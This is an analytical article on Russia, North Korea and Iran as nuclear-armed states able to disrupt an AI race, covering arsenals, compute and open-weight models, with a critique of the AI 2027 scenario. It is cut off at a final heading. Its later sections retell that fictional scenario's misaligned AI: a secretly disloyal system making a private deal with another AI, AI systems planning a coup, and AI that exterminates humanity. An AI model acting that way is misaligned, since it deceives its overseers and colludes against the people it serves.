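# Russia and other nuclear-armed spoiler states in scenarios of advanced AI

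## The states in question and what "spoiler" means

Most published scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe a contest between the United States and China. Russia rarely appears in them, although it holds more usable nuclear warheads than any other country, and North Korea and Iran appear even less. Few people expect any of the three to build the leading AI system, but all three could hurt a country that does, by means ranging from cyber attack and theft to, in Russia's case, nuclear war. A "spoiler state" is a country in that position.

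The omission is odd because much of the writing on AI concerns military power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that discussions of military AI generally leave out nuclear deterrence. They consider this a mistake because the United States and Russia can each already cause destruction on a planetary scale. Either could lose the AI race and still be able to destroy the winner. Some studies do include Russia, such as *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which examines AI within the three-sided nuclear rivalry of the United States, China and Russia. But it starts from the nuclear balance, and writers who start from the AI race tend to consider only two countries.

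### What the contest is about

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text and other data. The computing power needed to train and run these models is called compute, and analysts measure it in operations (FLOP) or specialised chips. The chips fill large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so compute is a physical asset with a specific location.

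Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Weights are just a file, so they are much easier to move than compute. Whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights, making the model "open-weight", while others guard them closely.

Much of the anxiety about the race concerns systems that do not yet exist. Goldstein and Salib take their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from OpenAI's charter, which describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had such a system well before anyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival.

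Nuclear weapons complicate that prospect because a country that can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, known as a second strike, gives others good reason not to attack it. Goldstein and Salib describe how AI might remove this obstacle. If one country's AI could disable another's arsenal, the first country could threaten a nuclear attack without fear of reprisal. If it could disable every other arsenal, it would soon be the only nuclear-armed country and could demand tribute or annex territory. They doubt that this would be easy, since the weapons are technically simple and many of them are on submarines. If arsenals survive, the loser of the AI race loses much of its influence abroad but can still defend its own territory. Whether any lead in AI is decisive therefore depends heavily on whether Russia's second strike survives it, so Russia's absence from so many scenarios is hard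 to defend.

### A word borrowed from peace negotiations

The term "spoiler" comes from research on how civil wars end. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (1997) used it for leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. He sorted them by what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as recognition, a share of power or safety for its followers. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind. A greedy spoiler falls between these, with aims that grow or shrink depending on the losses and risks of pursuing them. In a later version, published in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), the typology also covers whether a spoiler is inside or outside the agreement, how many spoilers there are, and whether the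 problem lies with the leader, the followers or both.

Stedman drew these distinctions to help custodians, the outside powers that oversee a peace, tell whether they could satisfy a spoiler or only defeat it. He thought that the success or failure of spoilers depended mainly on these custodians.

A technology race has no custodian, because the two governments with the most influence over the AI race are also the two trying to win it. There is also no agreement to break, so it makes little sense to ask whether a spoiler is inside or outside it. A spoiler's means extend beyond violence to theft, sabotage, threats and the sale of weapons to others.

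The largest change is in the word's moral weight. Nearly everyone outside the fighting wants a civil war to end, so a party that wrecks the peace is easy to condemn. But a state that slowed a reckless race to build superintelligence might benefit everyone else, even if its reasons were entirely selfish. An essay from E-International Relations notes that the term was criticised even in its original setting for its narrow definition and pejorative connotations. The objection to its connotations is stronger when the term is applied to AI.

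In neutral terms, a spoiler state is one that cannot win the contest for advanced AI but can damage, delay or reshape it for those who might. The definition depends on what a state can do, not on what it intends, so it includes governments that could disrupt the race but never do.

Stedman's three types of spoiler are still useful for describing intentions. If the Russian government wanted only an assurance that its nuclear deterrent would survive, it would be a limited spoiler, and a credible assurance might satisfy it. A greedy spoiler would demand concessions in return for restraint, and demand more whenever the other side seemed anxious. A total spoiler would accept no outcome in which a rival held superintelligence. Outsiders will struggle to tell these types apart, partly because a greedy government has good reason to pose as a total spoiler.

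Three other positions need separating from that of the spoiler:

- A **competitor** has a fair chance of building the leading system itself. The United States and China may sabotage each other, but they would do so in order to win.
- A **supplier** controls something the competitors need. The Netherlands, where the firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, is an example, and so is Taiwan, whose factories make many of those chips. A supplier can slow the race by refusing to sell, though it also earns its living from the race.
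- A **bystander** can neither build a leading system nor do much to hinder one. Most countries are in this position.

Russia, North Korea and Iran would all reject the label "spoiler". *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes President Vladimir Putin telling critics of his nuclear doctrine that he was not trying to scare anyone and calling it "a policy of nuclear deterrence". North Korean state media say a nuclear "shield and sword" has protected the country from operations like the one against Iran, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea’s nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*. Iran's Mehr News agency, in *IAEA issues new report on Iran's nuclear program* (2026), calls the American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites illegal. In Tehran's view, the United States and Israel are the ones that used force to wreck another country's technology.

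Russia, North Korea and Iran are all in open conflict with the United States or with countries it supports, though they do not share an ideology or a single set of aims. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counted six interstate armed conflicts in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Russia and North Korea fought Ukraine in one, and Iran fought Israel and the United States in another.

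### Russian and North Korean warheads

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, gives these estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads in storage for possible use, and the last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

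| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Of Russia's deployed warheads, about 892 are on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. About 810 more long-range warheads are in storage, along with about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, which are for shorter-range or defensive use. Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists publish the same totals, but Kristensen and Korda co-wrote both sets of estimates, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. US Strategic Command provided a better check in March 2026, when it put the Russian arsenal at approximately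 4,600 warheads. The US government had not disclosed such a figure in more than three decades, and the Federation's team raised its own estimate partly in response. The non-strategic estimate is the least reliable of these figures, and the team says it does not have high confidence in it.

Estimates of Russia's arsenal will probably become less accurate. New START, which capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each for Russia and the United States under the treaty's own counting rules, expired in February 2026, and Russia had released no data under it since September 2022. Russia says it will keep to the limits for now. If it abandoned them, it could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Loading the bombers would take hours or days and the submarines months, while the land-based missiles could take several years.

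An error of a few hundred warheads hardly matters for a second strike. Russia's submarines alone carry more warheads than China has in its entire stockpile.

North Korea's numbers are far less certain, and an error of the same size would matter a great deal there. Kristensen and Korda think the country has assembled about 60 warheads, up from 50 a year earlier, and has enough fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a weapon) for at least 90 in all. Gulf Times reported that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, spoke of "a few dozen warheads" in April 2026. At the other extreme, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a think tank's projection that the arsenal could reach 400 by 2040.

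The estimates vary so widely because the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country for years, and analysts must work from satellite images and guesses about production. They disagree even on plutonium. Kristensen and Korda's chapter gives about 40 kilograms, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives 66 to 81. Analysts disagree less about the direction of change. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites IAEA reports of enrichment plants operating at Kangson and Yongbyon and of a new building at Yongbyon that resembles the Kangson plant.

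North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, the last in 2017, so its ability to build a bomb is not in doubt. Its ability to retaliate after a first strike is less certain. NTI lists no North Korean submarine missile as operational, and a small land-based force is easier to find and destroy than Russia's.

### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and its government denies seeking one. The IAEA estimated that, as of 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The fuel at Iran's Bushehr power plant is enriched to 4.5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium to about 90 percent. Most of the technical work of enriching uranium from 4.5 to 90 percent is complete by the time it reaches 60 percent.

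Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites that same day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) reproduces the text of the IAEA's latest report, which describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, but Iran declared the agreement void in November.

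A second war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli forces again hit nuclear facilities. The most intense fighting wound down in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes American strikes and Iranian drone attacks in the Gulf as late as mid-November.

The IAEA wrote in its report of 13 November 2026 that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material from peaceful use. Its inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, or of a further 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They visited Bushehr in September but have had no access to any other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily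 News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. They have never inspected one enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency was due there the next day, when the bombing began.

None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify is a gap in international control, not evidence of diversion, and that the 440.9 kilograms are a historical figure, not a current inventory. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The same article quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruling out access to those sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether the uranium lies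 untouched under rubble or Iran has moved it. Any case for counting Iran as a spoiler must rest mainly on its other means of disruption.

### The other nuclear-armed states

Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel each have more warheads than North Korea, but lists of potential spoilers seldom include them because of their geopolitical alignments. Britain and France are American allies, and Britain draws its submarine missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy. Israel fought beside the United States in both wars against Iran. India's newer long-range weapons are meant to reach China, and Pakistan is focused on India. An American lead in AI would presumably alarm these governments less than it would alarm Moscow.

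That is a fair reason to leave them out for now, but it is weaker than it looks. Alignments change, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) quotes the institute's director, who names America's fraying relationships with its allies as one of two developments with a notable effect on global security. France has announced an increase in its arsenal and will no longer disclose the arsenal's size. Pakistan is perhaps the hardest to exclude. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and a Pakistani government that saw India gain access to far better AI might fear for its deterrent much as Russia's would. Israel's attacks on Iranian nuclear sites are also as clear a recent case as any of a state using force to stop a rival's technology.

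The usual list also depends on the United States being ahead in AI. If China led instead, several nuclear-armed US partners could be in Russia's current position.

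## What Russia, North Korea and Iran have and lack in AI

Russia is one of the few countries whose companies train their own large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Those companies have far too few chips to match the leading American or Chinese models, and North Korea and Iran have even fewer resources. Yet all three countries can run models that are months rather than years behind the best, because several Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download.

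### Russian compute

Analysts often count AI chips in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, published the article in its newsletter and separately calculated that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

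The best starting point for Russia is an estimate by T1, a Russian IT group, published in CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026). T1 counted the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s in commercial data centres and about 8,000 more on companies' own premises. The A100, the H100's predecessor, does roughly a third as much AI work, so Russia's stock would come to about 6,000 H100s, or 0.03 percent of the world total.

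T1's count is probably too low. T1 also valued the Russian market for AI chips at about 63 billion roubles in 2025, or roughly $750 million. At $30,000 apiece, that would buy 25,000 H100s in one year, four times the stock T1 counted. Middlemen's mark-ups may explain much of the difference. But T1 used company spending statistics and public data, which would probably miss military and intelligence systems. Even ten times T1's count would give Russia only 0.3 percent.

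Russia looks less weak in ordinary data centres. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* puts its total capacity at 1.8 gigawatts, against 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. Most of this presumably runs banking, shopping and other everyday services. Russia is slow to add more. The Moscow region was due to add only 66 megawatts in 2026, instead of the 199 originally planned. Energy is plentiful, and Kirill Dmitriev, one of Putin's envoys, boasts that Russia's is the cheapest and most abundant in the world for AI.

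Russia's best-known AI clusters are three supercomputers owned by Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine. Cotidianul's *Yandex, „Google-ul Rusiei”, lovită de trei ori în patru zile* places all three among the world's top 500, with the strongest, at Sasovo, ranked 19th. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) dates that ranking to 2022. The list is also a poor guide to AI today because many companies never enter their AI clusters in it.

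Ukrainian drones hit Sasovo, which houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers, on 8 October 2026. By 18 October they had struck four more data centres, including Sberbank's AI centre at Balakovo, according to Independent en Español's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. UA.News, a Ukrainian outlet relaying an investigation by T-invariant, reports that all three supercomputers are out of action indefinitely. Cleaning soot from the servers could take half a year, and replacing damaged A100 chips could take years. Yandex has not published a full assessment of the damage.

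Notizie.it, citing the business daily Kommersant, puts the loss at 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity. The two accounts are compatible because Yandex kept its AI chips in a few places, so Russia could lose a modest share of its data centres but a much larger share of the compute it uses to train models.

### Chips under sanctions

Russian firms assemble AI servers, but all of them run on foreign graphics processors, according to an executive quoted in CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026). Nvidia has left the Russian market, and Western sanctions restrict sales of advanced chips. Russian companies now buy chips through intermediaries in third countries, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reports that this route takes longer and costs several times as much.

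Sanctions have worked better against the best chips than against ordinary ones. An industry source told Kommersant in 2026 that Russia had enough entry-level cards but too few of the powerful ones needed to train large models, and that the shortage would push companies towards smaller, specialised models. The most popular card among one cloud provider's customers was Nvidia's A4000, a modest workstation chip. Another listed the H100 among the chips its customers wanted most, so some H100s are evidently reaching Russia.

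Chinese chips solve only part of the problem. A T1 executive told CNews that moving a model to a new supplier's chips in effect means rewriting its code, which he called an almost prohibitive barrier for large customers. Renting machines abroad is another option. The internet activist Mikhail Klimarev says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* that many Russian businesses are probably looking for computing capacity in Europe after the October strikes.

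Russia is also short of money for AI. An executive at Yadro, a Russian server maker, estimated that customers spent about 60 billion roubles on AI servers in 2025, while a rival firm put the market at 30 to 40 billion. Even the higher figure is about $700 million, whereas You puts annual global spending on AI infrastructure in the hundreds of billions. Private investors have contributed little. Newsbeast reports that Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in a year when OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion.

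### Russian models and the people who build them

Russia's two main model families are GigaChat, from Sberbank, and YandexGPT, whose technology also supports Yandex's assistant Alice. Officials disagree about how good they are. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin claimed in March 2026 that Alice had already surpassed foreign services, according to Business Magazine's *Russia Ready to Share AI Experience and Technologies, Says Prime Minister Mishustin* (2026). Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports that Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of Putin's staff, ranks Russia alongside the United States and China but concedes that its models may be 6 to 12 months behind.

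Users are less impressed with Russian models. LM Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In late 2025 the highest-ranked Russian model was 25th on its Russian-language list, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Newsbeast. These votes measure what people like more than how well a model solves hard problems. Even so, Russian developers should have had an advantage on the Russian-language list, since they make a point of serving Russian speakers well.

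A broader Stanford University index put Russia 28th of 36 countries for the overall strength of its AI industry. UNN's *Putin-technophobe hinders AI development in Russia, country loses IT specialists*, relaying The Times of London, notes that Luxembourg, Belgium and Ireland all ranked higher. The index covers more than a country's best model, so Luxembourg's higher rank does not mean it could build a better one than Sberbank.

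Part of Russia's "sovereign" AI is Chinese in origin. Yandex told developers in 2025 that it had started the training of YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Starting from another company's weights saves a great deal of compute, which makes it a sensible choice for a company short of chips. Sberbank says it trained its largest GigaChat model from scratch.

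The shortage of people is harder to measure. About 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of Russia's technology workforce, left in 2022 alone, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno. One former technology executive who left that year told Newsbeast that Russia had already lost the competition and could not catch up. However, emigrants may judge the country harshly, and Russia still produces talent. The news agency Regnum quotes the coach of the Russian team at the International AI Olympiad, who says the team has led the world in gold medals for three years. The larger problem is keeping such people and giving them enough chips to work with.

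### Putin in 2017 and in 2026

On 1 September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". People have since quoted the line as evidence of Russian ambition, usually without the rest of what he said. According to SBS's news report *Putin*, he also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its knowledge with other countries.

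Putin was still worried about an AI monopoly in 2023, when he warned against a Western one and promised a much more ambitious Russian strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West’s “AI monopoly”*. Samaa TV reported that at a forum in Kazakhstan in May 2026, he still described states and large companies as competing for leadership in AI.

At AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference in Moscow, on 26 November 2026, Putin recalled his 2017 remark and said the situation had changed dramatically. Having even the latest AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable long-term development", he said, in the translation given by Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). He argued that to lead, a country must also reorganise its government, industry and public services so that people and autonomous systems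 work well together.

Vladimir Putin proposed updating Russia's national AI strategy and extending it to 2036, according to the state news agency TASS. The current strategy dates from 2019 and runs to 2030. Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports that a presidential commission created in February will draft the changes.

Putin's speech can be read as a considered view of AI that many Western economists would not find odd. A country that uses adequate models throughout its economy could gain more than one that builds the best model but uses it little. Putin linked widespread adoption to Russia's shortage of workers. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he also pointed out that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive while their commercial success is uncertain, which could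 hurt the banks that finance them.

It also fits his concern with independence. He warned against a repeat of the time when foreign suppliers left and someone could press "a button" and make everything stop working. To protect against that, Russia needs a model it controls, but not necessarily the best one in the world.

The timing makes Putin's speech look more like an excuse. He gave it about six weeks after drones hit Russia's main AI computers, and only six months after he had described a contest for leadership. RIA Novosti Crimea reports that he admitted other countries were investing far more, but insisted that Russian specialists could compete intellectually. Because Russia cannot win by spending, he has an obvious reason to say that spending is not decisive.

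Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary, concludes that the truth probably lies between the two. That seems right, but its claim that the gap between leading American, Chinese and Russian systems has shrunk to a few percentage points on specialised tests is weak, because it is hard to reconcile with 25th place on a Russian-language ranking.

His proposals are better evidence of his aims than his wording. He still wants Russia to develop its own large general-purpose models and to build data centres and nuclear power stations to run them. So he has not given up on advanced AI, but he seems to have settled for owning a capable system instead of the leading one. He was also talking about today's AI, and did not say that Russia could tolerate an American superintelligence. He warned that AI could become a more powerful instrument of harm in military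 hands. The speech is therefore weak evidence that his government no longer cares who leads.

### North Korea and Iran

Far less is known about the other two countries. Most of the evidence comes from their own scientists, officials and state media, who have reason to exaggerate.

In a 2024 study for 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, Hyuk Kim found that North Korean researchers had worked on civilian uses of AI and on a wargame simulation using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. Some North Korean researchers had also worked with scholars in China. In March 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and had called for making unmanned systems and AI a top military priority. Outsiders cannot tell what the AI in these drones does, which could range from simple target recognition to choosing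 targets itself.

Iran has a larger academic base and more contact with foreign researchers. In 2021 it opened a supercomputer called Simorgh at Amirkabir University of Technology, with a reported speed of 0.56 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with about 21 for Yandex's strongest machine. In March 2025 Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform developed with Sharif University of Technology, but two wars have followed and the state of that work is unclear. Iranian commanders have claimed that the Abu Mahdi cruise missile uses AI to plan its route. As with the North Korean drones, no independent test supports the claim.

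There is no reliable public count of the AI chips in either country. American export controls bar the sale of advanced chips to both, and UN sanctions forbid the sale of most electronics to North Korea. However, a server full of chips is small and valuable enough to smuggle, so either country could have a few modest clusters even though no large ones are known. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model would be much harder to hide, because it would draw as much electricity as a city.

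Neither country depends entirely on its own models. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to North Korean and Iranian hacking groups, which had been using OpenAI's models for research and coding. The companies can block the accounts they detect, but they cannot block the use of a model whose weights are already on someone else's computer.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

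Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Researchers measure this kind of lag as the time an open-weight model takes to match the performance of an earlier model. The result depends on the tests they choose. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. The Institute's estimate is less affected by this problem because it concerns practical skills, but its sample is small, with only two models and one field.

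The true lag may also be longer than the published figures. AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and sometimes withhold a model altogether, so a count that starts at public release underestimates the lag. A four-month lag also means a larger gap in ability when the frontier is moving quickly.

Even a lag of a year would matter less to a spoiler state than to a company, which may lose customers if its model is second-best. A government that wants help with hacking, propaganda or weapons research only needs a model good enough for the job. If Oreshkin is right that Russian models are 6 to 12 months behind, the best downloadable Chinese models are probably ahead of them. Russia's own models are therefore a poor measure of the AI its government can use, and this is even more true of North Korea and Iran.

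Any government can afford to deploy a leading language model. Analysts at MWS Cloud put the average cost of doing so in Russia at 38.8 million roubles in summer 2026, almost three times the 2025 figure, according to CNews. That is about half a million dollars at 80 roubles to the dollar. Sanctions might raise the cost for North Korea, but probably not enough to deter it.

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up about a terabyte of memory if each parameter occupies one byte. Two servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s each could hold it. By T1's count, Russia's entire stock of AI chips could hold about 1,100 copies, while the world's 20 million H100 equivalents could hold more than a million. Each copy can handle many requests at once, so 1,100 would be plenty for a large intelligence operation but far too few to compete with a company that used huge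 numbers of copies to do AI research and build the next model.

A state using published weights still needs skilled operators. A model can write code or suggest a plan, but someone has to choose the target, recognise bad advice and fix what goes wrong. Russia has many people who can do this despite its losses since 2022. North Korea and Iran have smaller groups with experience in hacking. The need for such people may shrink as models learn to complete longer tasks without help, which would benefit North Korea more than Russia.

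Stolen weights could close the remaining gap of several months, and partners could supply more chips. Otherwise, all three countries depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. The companies could stop, or the Chinese government could make them stop. Models already published would keep working but fall further behind each month.

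## How scenarios of advanced AI treat these states

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of advanced AI, mentions Russia four times and never mentions North Korea or Iran. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's models take over more and more of the company's AI research, and by September 2027 they are better at it than any human. The company's researchers then find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it.

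From there, the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and the AI systems that follow it wipe out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models, and people stay in control of a world that the United States dominates.

*AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not a recommendation. Its omissions are therefore a guide to what its writers thought would not matter much, but only a rough one, because the scenario follows a single path and they explored many other branches while writing it.

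### Russia's four appearances

| Date in the story | What Russia does | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Tries to steal OpenBrain's best model | The attempt fails |
| October 2027 | Uses propaganda bots to turn Americans against AI | The bots add to a public backlash |
| October 2027 | Joins summits that demand a pause | Nothing |
| February 2028, slowdown ending only | Voices resentment and hints at "strategic countermeasures" | Nothing |

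Russia takes the initiative twice and reacts twice. It does not appear in the race ending, and none of the footnotes names it.

In AI 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. In an appendix about the theft, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that Russia was trying to do the same but had waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places. Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training more efficient, but "these aren't very useful" without a notable Russian AGI project.

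The remark about secrets is well reasoned, because a better training method mainly helps a country with enough chips to train large models, and Russia has a tiny share of the world's compute. But Russia's failure to get the weights depends on an assumption about Russian spying, and the scenario gives no evidence for it. The published PDF and the current web page differ on how China carries out its theft, but their sentences on Russia are identical.

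AI 2027 values a stolen model mostly by how much it speeds up the thief's AI research, and estimates that an earlier model, Agent-1, would make Chinese research nearly 50 percent faster. If the Russian theft of Agent-2 had succeeded, Russia would have gained little by that measure. But Agent-2 is also only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and the Pentagon wants it because thousands of copies could search for weaknesses at once. The model file is about 3 terabytes, so one copy would fit on five servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100 chips each. By T1's count, Russia's AI chips could hold about 450 copies, which is fewer than the Pentagon has in mind but would still be a large addition to any country's hacking force.

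*AI 2027* takes the danger of stolen model weights seriously when the thief is not a state. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. The American government in the scenario believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. A state with its own laboratories and trained hackers could presumably do at least as much damage, though it would have more to lose.

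### The propaganda bots and the 6–4 vote

In *AI 2027*, Russia affects the plot only through propaganda. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment to the *New York Times*. Russian and Chinese bots, which have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, help inflame the reaction. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House increases its control over OpenBrain by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

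In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee's vote determines which ending occurs. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, where humanity goes extinct, and 6–4 to slow down in the other, where humanity survives. Two members switching sides would change the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to the members' own fear of misalignment and "immense public pressure".

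The bots probably had little effect on the vote, since Americans in the story already distrust AI and a leaked memo about an out-of-control system would cause an uproar without foreign help. But if Russian propaganda did affect the vote, it made human survival more likely, even if the Russian government wanted only to hold back an American technology. The scenario does not discuss this implication of its plot.

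Russia's presence at the October summits achieves much less. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and call for a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the American government does not stop. In the race ending, China later offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. If China cannot get a pause by offering concessions, Russia is unlikely to get one by attending a summit. Russia would need to offer something the United States wanted or threaten something the United States feared, and it does neither in the story.

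Russia's hint at "strategic countermeasures" comes closest to a threat. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, the American president has chosen a strategy called "We win, they lose", and both leading countries are setting up special economic zones to mass-produce robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues give Russia's response one sentence and do not explain the countermeasures, which could range from cyber attacks to new nuclear deployments. Russia does not appear in the story again.

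### A treaty between two countries

In July 2028 the United States and China agree on a public treaty, with their AI systems doing most of the negotiating. The American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its makers, but the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is secretly disloyal to its own. The treaty gives both governments nearly everything they want. The two systems also make a private bargain that gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. No other country takes part in either agreement.

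Under the enforcement plan, the two systems will jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries will then gradually replace their existing chips. They do not need to find every hidden data centre, because once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that broke the treaty would first have to overcome its own infrastructure.

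There is a good case for leaving Russia out of such a treaty. In an appendix on verification, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that because AI research depends on compute, a secret cluster with 5 percent of the previous compute could continue research at only about 5 percent of the previous speed, which might be tolerable for a while. Russia has well under 1 percent of the world's compute, so a Russian project outside the treaty would be a smaller worry than the cheating that Kokotajlo and colleagues already expect from China and the United States.

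The same reasoning suggests that some other countries should have taken part in the treaty negotiations. In *AI 2027*, American companies hold 70 percent of the world's compute in August 2027 and China holds 10 percent. The remaining 20 percent is twice China's share. It may be too scattered to train a leading model, but the scenario does not say who owns it or whether the treaty covers it.

The plan is weak against Russia because controlling most of the chips secures the treaty only if military strength depends on those chips. That may be nearly true of an American or Chinese army full of robots, but Russia's nuclear missiles work without American or Chinese data centres, so replacing chips would give Consensus-1 no control over them. Of all the countries outside the treaty, Russia has the greatest means to threaten it and the least reason to welcome it, since the treaty settles the future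 without giving Russia any part in it.

The omission is harder to excuse around 2030, when pro-democracy protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that AI systems on both sides have planned for years. "Similar events play out in other countries", and governments join a world federation that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. Russia's government must either fall or join. Either would be extraordinary in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not describe how its leaders respond as they lose power. The leaders might not understand what is happening until too late, or a superintelligence might buy them off or disarm them. Any of these would be a sufficient explanation, but the scenario does not include one.

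The race ending also has a deal, made in 2029. In this ending, Consensus-1 serves only the misaligned AI systems that designed it, though it is supposed to want the flourishing of America and China, "along with everyone else". Russia's absence matters less here because the AI systems have outmanoeuvred every government. Other countries watch two years of frantic arms-building "in horror" but do nothing to stop it.

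### Nuclear deterrence without Russia

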